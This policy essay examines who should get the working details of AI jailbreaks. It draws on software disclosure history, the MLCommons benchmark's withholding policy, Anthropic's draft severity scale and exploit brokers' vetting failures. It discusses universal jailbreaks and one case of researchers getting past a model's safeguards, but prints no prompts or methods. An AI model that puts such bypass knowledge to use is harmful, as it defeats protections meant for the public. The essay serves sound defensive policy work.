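# Credential-gated access to attack knowledge about AI models, and its record in software security and biology

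## What attack knowledge about AI models is and how it can be released

Companies that offer AI models such as Claude and GPT train them to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful exchanges. People still get past these safeguards. Attack knowledge is information that helps someone do this, or make any other system misbehave. It ranges from a general description of a weakness to a ready-to-use prompt or program. Much of it concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

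Whoever finds a jailbreak has to decide who gets the working details. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that this decision often goes badly at present, with many AI companies offering no channel for such reports and many finders posting their jailbreaks on X. One proposed answer is credential-gated access, which gives details only to people who have passed vetting, a check of their identity, affiliation, purpose and record. People in software security have argued over similar schemes for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

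### One finding at four levels of detail

Suppose a researcher tests an invented chat model, Model M, whose maker has trained it to refuse help with weapons. She finds a universal jailbreak. She could describe it in four ways:

1. Someone can break Model M's safeguards.
2. The attack belongs to a broad type: it disguises the purpose of a request.
3. The method: what the disguise consists of, how she builds it and why the safeguards miss it, in enough detail for a competent reader to write a new version.
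4. The prompt itself, which anyone can paste into Model M.

The first level gives an attacker almost nothing. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now routinely publishes at this level. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor (the product's maker), the product and the date on which details will follow. Willis (2025), explaining the policy when its trial began, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It helps companies that build on the faulty product, because they know to expect a fix. For everyone else, a bare announcement is hard to check and easy to dismiss. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) recalled that when researchers announced flaws without details, software companies called them "theoretical" and ignored them.

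At the second level, an attacker learns where to look. This knowledge may be more useful for attacking AI models than for attacking software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Someone who knows which family of techniques works on Model M can try combinations until one succeeds. Other AI companies can also test their own models against that family, and policymakers learn what kind of failure they face.

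The third level, the method, saves an attacker most of the research. Some jailbreaks still need skilled prompting and many retries, while others succeed on the first or second try. The method also helps the maker of Model M a great deal, because the maker can use it to anticipate variants and write a fix that covers more than one prompt.

The fourth level is a proof of concept, a working input that demonstrates the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) publishes proofs of concept for software and argues that they let defenders test a fix, detect some attacks and decide what to patch first. It also argues that they seldom help attackers much, because a typical report covers one flaw in a chain and an attacker still has to build the rest. This argument applies poorly to a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who wants forbidden instructions from Model M can reuse the prompt and change only the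 question. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps the attack strings in its jailbreak benchmark private and cites "cybersecurity norms", but people in software security have long disagreed about publishing attacks, and Project Zero takes the opposite side.

Few people can use the upper levels for defence. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued that ordinary users need to know which products a flaw affects, what damage it allows and what to do about it. He wrote that explaining the flaw itself adds nothing for them, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin. The point is stronger for Model M, because its users have no patch to install. Only the model's maker, the makers of similar models, and researchers who test or build safeguards can act on the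 method or the prompt. They are few enough to make a gate conceivable, though it is unclear exactly who belongs in the last group.

### The release choices

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from the centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988, sorts releases by how much is disclosed and to whom. Four of its options are relevant to attack knowledge about AI models.

Full publication gives everyone all the details of a flaw, sometimes before the vendor has heard of it. Independent researchers have traditionally supported this approach. Schneier defends it on economic grounds, arguing that vendors treat a flaw as a publicity problem because it mostly hurts users, and fix it when the publicity gets bad enough. He adds that secrecy would not keep attackers out, because they find flaws themselves. Vendors disagreed. Culp pointed to five computer worms from 2001, all of which exploited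 flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some used identical code and even the same file names. This is good evidence of copying, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented the worms. Culp conceded that people would go on writing worms, but he hoped to "raise the bar" for novices. His account is also evidence against the idea that publication makes users protect themselves, since vendors had released some of the patches as much as a year before the worms struck.

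Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the details stay secret while the vendor works on a fix, and publication follows after the fix or an agreed time. Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days and, if a fix arrives in time, allows another 30 for users to install it. The team adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors set the schedule, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of its reported flaws under deadline. Schneier accepts the arrangement but says it works only while full publication remains a credible threat. Governments now back coordinated disclosure too. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch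 and British counterparts. It urges vendors to agree time frames with researchers and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid the signer to share information.

Restricted access also keeps details within a limited group, but nobody promises to publish them later. Some vendors have long preferred to tell only their own customers about a flaw. According to CERT/CC, they hope fewer attackers will hear of it and want to avoid bad press. The approach is often impractical for widely used or open-source software, because nobody can list all the users. Exploit brokers, which buy attack code from its finders and resell it, usually to governments, restrict access for commercial reasons. An early example in AI is a pilot in which developers tell one another about serious risks and remedies, described in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* by Anthropic, the maker of Claude.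 Mozilla's 0DIN, which collects reports of AI flaws, falls between this option and the previous one. It publishes some reports and sells customers access hundreds of days earlier. Its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 reports as public and 767 as hidden.

The last option is to keep the flaw secret. A finder may tell nobody and hope that no attacker finds it, or a vendor may learn of the flaw and bind the finder to silence. CERT/CC notes that data on the results is hard to get because the flaws are hidden. AI companies' bounty programmes for jailbreaks come close to this option because they impose open-ended NDAs.

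### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

All four options were developed for software, and jailbreaks fit them awkwardly. One reason is that AI systems operate on probabilistic rules learned from data (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*), so the same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and change it.

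Fixes for AI models can also be partial. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This would be unusual for a software fix. If a fix stopped exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its users may cut an attacker off long before the hundredth try. Anthropic also says that whatever gets through in this case lacks the detail to help an attacker. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

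Whether jailbreaks have clean fixes is in dispute. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, raised the question in 2018 of what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google thinks disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks because such problems need long-term work across disciplines. They disagree with Google, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views can be right, but about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company also says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

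An embargo is based on the assumption that publishing the details of an attack will eventually do little damage. Google Project Zero's record suggests that this is nearly always true for software. If no such time is in sight for a particular jailbreak, the finder must either publish a working attack or withhold the details indefinitely. The case for restricted access is strongest in those situations.

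A jailbreak that works on Model M may also work on a competitor's model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each company. (They use "universal" for flaws that affect many models, not for jailbreaks that work on many requests.) *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to every organisation subscribed to the relevant model or type of harm. This would warn more organisations, but it would also give more people access to the attack.

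AI companies that run their models on their own servers have an advantage over software vendors because they can update a model for everyone at once. Software users remain exposed until a fix reaches their own devices, and Willis describes how long that can take when one company's fix must first pass through another company's product. These AI companies also don't have to distribute a patch, which attackers often study to work out a software flaw that the vendor has tried to keep quiet. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lack these advantages. They can release a safer version but cannot repair or withdraw the copies already on other people's machines, and a jailbreak for those copies keeps working for as long as anyone runs them.

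Some researchers doubt that AI flaws need separate treatment. Piao and colleagues note that if a command leaks private data, it can be called a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. Vendors largely act on this view. Of the 264 AI vendors in the study, 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Among policies that did cover AI flaws, 90% included attacks that copy a model and 27% included jailbreaks. A jailbreak often gets a model to answer a question it should have refused without breaching any traditional security boundary, so it tends to fall outside the channels built for software.

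### Restricting knowledge and restricting a model

AI companies restrict access to dangerous things, but mostly to the models themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. This arrangement limits who may use a capability, whereas restricting attack knowledge would limit who may learn how to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

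Restrictions on attack knowledge and restrictions on models are easy to confuse because each affects the other. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public some of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5's approved users, so a leak of attack knowledge can undo a restriction on a model. A jailbreak can also lead to new restrictions. Three days after the release, the US government responded to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone; Fable 5 returned on July 1. The company had objected that the jailbreak was narrow, and its tests found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic said that the government's letter contained no specifics and that the only evidence offered at first was verbal, so the company had to respond to something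 close to a first-level description.

Access to a model is also easier to control than access to a jailbreak prompt. The company can record what an approved user does with the model and revoke access at any time. Nobody can take back a prompt that someone has read, and the reader can share it in seconds. Good behavior by Mythos 5 users would therefore be weak evidence that the same people could keep a jailbreak secret.

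### When restriction would reduce harm

Restricting attack knowledge can reduce harm if it denies attackers something they would otherwise have used, without hindering defenders too much. The restriction must cover the details that help an attacker, which for Model M probably means the prompt and much of the method. Vetting must also admit the people who can repair or test models and exclude those who would misuse what they learn.

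For gated access to work, leaks must be rare. CISA and its partner agencies warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident, and partly for that reason Google Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties. Attackers must also take long enough to find the same jailbreak on their own for the delay to be useful, because if they find it within a week, gating will mainly have kept the information from defenders.

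Defenders must still get what they need, including those with no famous employer to vouch for them. This condition is in tension with the one about leaks, because every researcher given access can test a safeguard but can also pass the prompt on. A scheme that looks safe may therefore have prevented leaks by turning away the people who would have fixed the model.

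## Deciding which details to restrict

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a useful general account of how to choose which details of attack knowledge to restrict. It starts from a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew their arguments from that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial release was futile. One of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that practices developed for software flaws would suit AI, and they set out what the choice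 of details depends on.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publication matters less if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers anyway. Researchers often add that some other group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every researcher could justify publishing by saying that others will.

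Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without money and further expertise. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight helps very capable attackers who fell just short of it, while finished code mostly helps the less skilled, because experts could have rebuilt it from the paper. For Model M, publishing the method would mainly help people with some practice at attacking models, whereas publishing the prompt would help almost anyone, since they would only have to type it in.

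Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, also built a detector for its output. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

How much a detail helps defenders depends on whether they already know it, how many people will work on a fix, and whether a good fix exists. One may not exist if the weakness is built into the fundamentals of the system rather than superficial. The benefit also depends on how easily the fix can spread. A website's owner can fix the site for everyone at once, but some fixes require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

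Software does well on nearly all of these counts. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws for themselves, so keeping the flaws secret hinders them less. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

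Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is more like research on lock flaws than research on software flaws, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to patch. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. A patch can't remove that trust, and few people would want to lose it entirely. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

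This conclusion only partly applies to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with AI as a tool for attacking society, while a jailbreak is an attack on an AI system, and the system's owner may be able to repair it. If a company hosts its own model and can fully block a jailbreak, the usual software argument for publishing after the fix applies. Open-weight models are more like the master-keyed locks, and so are hosted models when a jailbreak has no clean fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors therefore favour restricting some jailbreaks and publishing others, and a blanket rule for all AI attack knowledge would be wrong in many cases.

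They also leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories' work. A researcher who finds that publication would harm security on balance still has to weigh that harm against those benefits.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

Most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did not publish those in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, and they explained their decision item by item. The benchmark, released in October 2026, tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Its main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's share of safe answers between the two conditions. The gap averaged about 8 percentage points.

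| Material | Open to everyone | Open to authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap; results by type of harm and type of attack, pooled over all eight models | Prompts and responses for each model, human ratings, scoring records |
| Attacks | The classification of attack types | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and the record of which attack went with which request |
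| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, prompts, thresholds and rules for combining verdicts |

MLCommons publishes the second of the four levels of detail in the Model M example and withholds the prompt and most of the method. It also reports which types of attack work best on average and which models are weakest overall, but not which types work best on each model, which would be more useful to an attacker.

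The policy treats every publication as irreversible, because MLCommons can release a withheld prompt later but can't recall a published one. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. The typical harm from a jailbreak for weapons advice is close to zero, because nearly every reader will do nothing dangerous with it, but a single reader could in principle contribute to a catastrophe.

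For each type of harm, MLCommons considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are and which they lack, information or materials, because a jailbreak supplies only information. MLCommons concluded that specialised knowledge is a real barrier to weapons of mass destruction, and it expects never to publish more than pooled results for that category.

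Severity was not the only consideration. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, and it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. MLCommons still expects to publish individual models' results for it in future, because child-safety experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to such abuse. These results would show how often a model fails without giving an abuser a prompt to copy.

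For now, MLCommons withholds each model's results for every category of harm because of concerns about accuracy, not misuse. A member organisation proposed publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and the benchmark can't yet supply adequate ones. The automated judge makes more errors than MLCommons wants, and each category has only 24 original requests. A wrong figure could unfairly damage a company's reputation or falsely reassure its customers.

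The policy's weak point is the word "realistic". Maple and colleagues list the factors they considered but don't explain how to weigh them, so two careful people could apply the policy to the same prompt and disagree. A sufficiently imaginative reviewer could describe a realistic catastrophe for almost any jailbreak.

MLCommons also withholds prompts to stop developers from training models specifically to pass the test. A developer who knows the exact prompts can train a model to refuse them, and the model's score will rise even if slightly different prompts still work. Developers could similarly tune a model to score well with the automated judge if they knew its internals. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the same reason in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for keeping its benchmark items private. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires researchers who submit attacks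 to make them public so that others can reproduce the results.

This second motive probably matters more for MLCommons. The consortium collected all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could already find many of them. Withholding the set still has the modest benefit of denying attackers finished prompts and a tested selection, but it does much more to protect the test, since developers would otherwise know exactly what to train on.

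The two motives also conflict over who should have access. The developer of a vulnerable model should be the first to see the prompt if the goal is to prevent misuse, and the last if the goal is to protect a test. MLCommons would tell developers the general mechanism of a failure and withhold the test items. That makes sense for a benchmark, but in a scheme for reporting new jailbreaks it would keep the working attack from the people best placed to block it.

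### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic has drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to grade individual jailbreaks, which MLCommons's policy does not do. The company proposed it on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5 after the government's order, and published the draft a few days later. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so a jailbreak for biological weapons would need a separate one. It is meant to let companies and governments discuss severity in the same terms. Anthropic did not write it as a rule for deciding what to publish, although it is an obvious candidate for one.

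A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the grading.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or hacking tasks the same technique works on.
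- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum sets one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. In one of the company's examples, reported by SecurityBrief UK, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4.

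A grader may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several grounds for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak may also have no quick fix, or become more dangerous when combined with other known findings.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in Java applications worldwide. The flaw became public in December 2021 and received the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds this flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour adds nothing to what attackers can do and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

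This turns Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor, what attackers would have anyway, into a score. It seems right for decisions about secrecy, because hiding something that every scanner can find protects nobody. But a jailbreak's grade can also fall because a competitor has released a powerful model with weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the general problem in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). If each company measures its risk against a moving baseline, overall risk may climb gradually through "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this but may handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum leaves open which baseline to use.

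Discoverability is harder to use when deciding what to restrict, because keeping a jailbreak confidential lowers its score. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0. IT Brief New Zealand describes an intermediate score for techniques that testers could find with standard effort. If an approved recipient leaks a confidential jailbreak, its score rises and may push it into a higher level, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

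This is a sensible measure of danger today, since a secret jailbreak is less dangerous than one on a public forum, but it is circular as a guide to what to restrict. A jailbreak may rate low only because people are keeping it secret, and publishing it because of that low rating would make the rating wrong. The simplest remedy is to give the jailbreak the full discoverability score, as if it were already public, and base the decision on that result. The ordinary score would still be useful for deciding how urgently to fix the model.

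### One finding under both schemes

Suppose the researcher's universal jailbreak of Model M also works on requests for help with hacking. She has told only the model's maker. Amateurs can get attack code they could not have written or found elsewhere by pasting in one prompt, though experts gain little.

On Anthropic's scale, capability gain would be above zero but well short of 4. Breadth and ease of weaponization would both be high. Discoverability could be 0, because the researcher is keeping the prompt confidential and we can suppose it took her months of specialist work to find. The total would probably be below critical. If someone leaked the prompt, discoverability would rise to its maximum and the jailbreak might move up a level.

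MLCommons would withhold the prompt from the first day, even though the prompt is still secret, because the organization's policy is to consider what could happen after publication. This is the better test for deciding what to restrict. MLCommons would also judge the jailbreak mainly on the weapons advice it unlocks, as in the original example. The hacking scale doesn't cover such advice, so a grader who relied on the scale alone would miss the jailbreak's worst use.

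The two schemes also diverge over time. Suppose that six months later someone releases a free model that answers the same hacking requests without a jailbreak. On Anthropic's scale, capability gain falls to zero and the finding becomes CJS-0, even if the prompt is widely available online. Under MLCommons's policy, the worst realistic harm from hacking has also shrunk, but the prompt may still be a good test of other models, and publishing it would spoil the test. If the prompt were useful only for hacking and nobody needed it as a test item, Anthropic's approach would give the more sensible answer, because keeping the prompt secret would burden researchers without protecting anyone.

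Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks for review. Under a similar arrangement, Model M's maker would have the prompt and could work on a fix. If the prompt were an MLCommons test item, the maker would learn only the general mechanism.

### Who should grade a finding

An obvious objection to Anthropic's scale is that a company should not grade jailbreaks of its own models. A high grade can bring bad press and worry customers, and the order on Fable 5 showed that a government may act on its own view of severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give some evidence that this concern matters in practice. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release, and the two report that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards. These disputes don't necessarily show bias, since a finder may also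 exaggerate in the hope of a bounty or attention, but the developer makes the final decision.

Restriction makes the problem worse. If a company gives a jailbreak a low grade and forbids the person who found it from discussing it, nobody else can tell whether the grade was fair.

A published rubric would help in deciding which details to restrict. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors whose models are affected counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models affected counts for 15%. Flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output count for 30% each. Suppose the Model M jailbreak affects one of five vendors and two of ten models, and 0DIN gives it full marks for flexibility and half marks for danger. Its score is 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 5.3. Anyone with the same inputs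 can repeat the calculation. The formula doesn't include secrecy, so a leak would not change the score.

AI companies are moving towards a common rubric as well. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared rubric would make it harder for a company to grade its own failures more leniently than its competitors grade theirs.

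However, someone still has to judge each score in a rubric, such as whether a model's output would significantly speed up an expert, and a company that wants a low total can choose low scores on each axis. Anthropic's rule against lowering the result doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the grader has added up the scores. An outsider needs to see the prompt and the model's output to check the scores.

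Outside reviewers could do that if the scheme gave them access. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should not depend on developers' assurances alone, and MLCommons keeps its evidence so that authorised auditors and researchers can examine it. MLCommons has had little outside review so far. One member organisation has reviewed how it implemented the attacks, but a member of the consortium is only partly an outsider. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the approach to their category. Their review was closer to independent advice, but it covered the policy and not individual attacks.

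Independent grading also means more people could leak a prompt. Graders have to read a prompt before anyone knows its grade, so the scheme has to vet them as strictly as it would vet applicants for its most dangerous material.

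## Checking who may receive attack knowledge

Whoever runs a scheme to restrict attack knowledge has to decide who may have it, starting with the scheme's own graders. An applicant's identity, employer, purpose and record differ in how easy they are to check.

Identity is the easiest thing to check, because an applicant can show a government document and a live photograph. A company register can confirm that an employer exists, but not what it does. The vetter mostly has to take the applicant's word about purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may plan to fix them or to break in, and the request reads the same either way. A record of published research or reported flaws is better evidence of good faith, but a capable student may have no such record and be hard to tell on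 paper from a criminal who has never been caught.

No check can establish what someone will do later, because people run into debt, change jobs or receive offers. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, describes a thief who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and then managed an American defence contractor's exploit business. That career would have satisfied almost any vetter. Vetting a recipient also reveals little about who else will see the material, because the prompt ends up on a laptop, in a shared folder or in a colleague's inbox.

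Suppose 1,000 people ask for the Model M jailbreak prompt and ten of them intend to misuse it. Suppose also that a good check stops nine of the ten and wrongly rejects one honest applicant in twenty. The check turns away about 50 honest people and still admits one attacker, which may be enough for the prompt to end up on a public forum.

### How exploit brokers choose their customers

Exploit brokers have been vetting buyers of attack knowledge for longer than AI companies have. The finder of an exploit usually starts by telling a broker which product it works on and how reliably, without revealing the flaw. The broker tests the exploit before buying it, and often pays in instalments that stop if the product's maker fixes the flaw. In 2013, for example, a freelance researcher sold an exploit for Adobe's Flash player to the Italian spyware company Hacking Team for $45,000, paid over three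 months. Brokers resell exploits either to one exclusive customer or to several subscribers, under contracts that forbid customers to pass them on.

These buyers have a reason for secrecy that someone given a jailbreak for free does not. An exploit loses its value once the vendor learns of it, so a government that has paid a large sum for one wants as few people as possible to know about it.

Brokers have said a little about whom they sell to. VUPEN, a French company, told *Forbes* in 2012 that it sold only to NATO governments and their partners and used its own process to exclude undemocratic countries. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, conceded that a seller cannot make sure a buyer won't hand the exploit to another agency. Zerodium, which Bekrar founded in 2015, described its customers as government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab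 Emirates, told TechCrunch in 2024 that it follows American sanctions and would not sell to countries such as Russia, Iran or Sudan.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Through a public-records request, the news site MuckRock obtained a 2012 contract under which the US National Security Agency (NSA) subscribed to VUPEN's service. The contract confirms one customer of the kind VUPEN said it had. But a broker's critics worry about the customers it would not mention, and records requests to friendly governments will not reveal those.

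Good credentials alone don't settle whether someone should receive an exploit. Uren points out that the NSA is reluctant to share its tools with other American agencies. The NSA uses exploits sparingly so that they keep working for years, whereas the FBI wants evidence for a particular case and may have to explain its methods in court. Both are legitimate users by any ordinary standard, but the NSA worries about how carefully the other agency would handle the tool, and a check of identity and employer doesn't measure that.

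Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertises the opposite customer policy from VUPEN's. According to Uren, it claims to resell exploits to non-NATO buyers, including the Russian government. It may well vet its customers carefully, but it does so to keep exploits from different people. Anyone who runs a gate for jailbreaks would likewise have to say whose misuse they want to prevent, because "legitimate users only" doesn't specify that. People whom Western brokers would turn away can also sell to Operation Zero instead.

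### Hacking Team's policy and its customers

Hacking Team is a rare case in which outsiders could compare a seller's stated policy with its records. Its published policy was to sell only to governments, refuse countries on American, European, UN or NATO blacklists, and have a panel of technical and legal advisers review potential sales. In July 2015 an intruder released about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files.

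The files contained a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's national intelligence service. Sudan was then under a UN arms embargo because of the war in Darfur. A customer list marked Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported", while other customers had labels such as active or expired. Ethiopia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia also appeared in the records. Cora Currier and Morgan Marquis-Boire, who went through the emails for *The Intercept*, reported that the company cut Sudan off only in November 2014, after a UN panel began asking about it.

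The failure in Ethiopia was different because the problem became public after the sale. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported in 2014 that Hacking Team's spyware had been used against Ethiopian journalists abroad. Hacking Team suspended the customer after a second report in 2015, but its staff then discussed a new contract. A seller that reconsiders a sale has to be willing to lose the revenue, and Hacking Team apparently found that hard.

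Hacking Team maintained that it had always followed the law. That may be true, since European export licensing for such spyware began only around the end of 2014, but the company's own policy promised more than legal compliance. This case does not show that every broker behaves this way, because Hacking Team was already notorious when the intruder chose it. A more scrupulous company might have looked better after the same kind of breach, but customers and critics could not have told the two kinds of company apart beforehand.

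Netragard, an American company that brokered exploits, had sold to Hacking Team. It closed its exploit business within weeks of the leak, and its founder, Adriel Desautels, said the episode had proved that the company could not adequately vet new buyers' ethics and intentions. Like any company that sells to a reseller, Netragard depended on the reseller's vetting, though it may also have preferred not to know more. Hacking Team's business survived the scandal through Memento Labs, which formed from its remnants. Memento Labs has allegedly been involved in hacking media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia and Belarus, according to the newsletter in which Uren's article appeared.

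### How criminals got vetted hacking tools

Companies that sell tools for authorised security testing have a harder time screening buyers than brokers do, because they want thousands of customers. Cobalt Strike, sold by the American company Fortra, and its smaller competitor Brute Ratel let testers imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. Both sellers screen buyers, but criminals have used both products.

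Someone who would fail the screening can get the tool through a respectable buyer. The ransomware gang Conti spent about $60,000 on a Cobalt Strike licence in 2021, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, who read the gang's leaked chats. About half of that went to a legitimate company that bought the licence for the gang. The vetting therefore roughly doubled the price, which a gang with Conti's income could easily afford.

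In July 2022 the security firm AdvIntel told BleepingComputer that former Conti members were setting up fake American companies to pass Brute Ratel's checks. Chetan Nayak, who created the tool, told the same outlet that a disgruntled employee of a real customer had leaked a licence. He could identify the licence from the attackers' files and revoke it. By September, however, criminals were sharing a cracked copy that needed no valid licence, so revoking licences could not stop them from using it.

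Cracked copies were a much larger problem for Cobalt Strike. Google researchers counted 34 cracked releases in 2022. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, obtained an American court order that let them disrupt servers running illegal copies. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them within the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% over two years.

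The 80% figure is impressive, but Fortra sells the product and did the counting, and it can count only the copies it sees. Some criminals had also moved to other tools, including Sliver, which is free, so attacks may not have fallen by anywhere near 80%.

It would also be difficult to repeat with jailbreaks. A copy of Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server that its operator controls, which investigators can find and have shut down. A jailbreak prompt is only text, so nobody could search for copies on people's computers. The maker of Model M could look for the prompt in its own traffic, but nobody could tell if someone used it on an open-weight model.

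### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI has described its vetting in more detail than the brokers did. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 so that security professionals could use its models for work that the ordinary safeguards often block. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. In April the company added tiers and aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026)).

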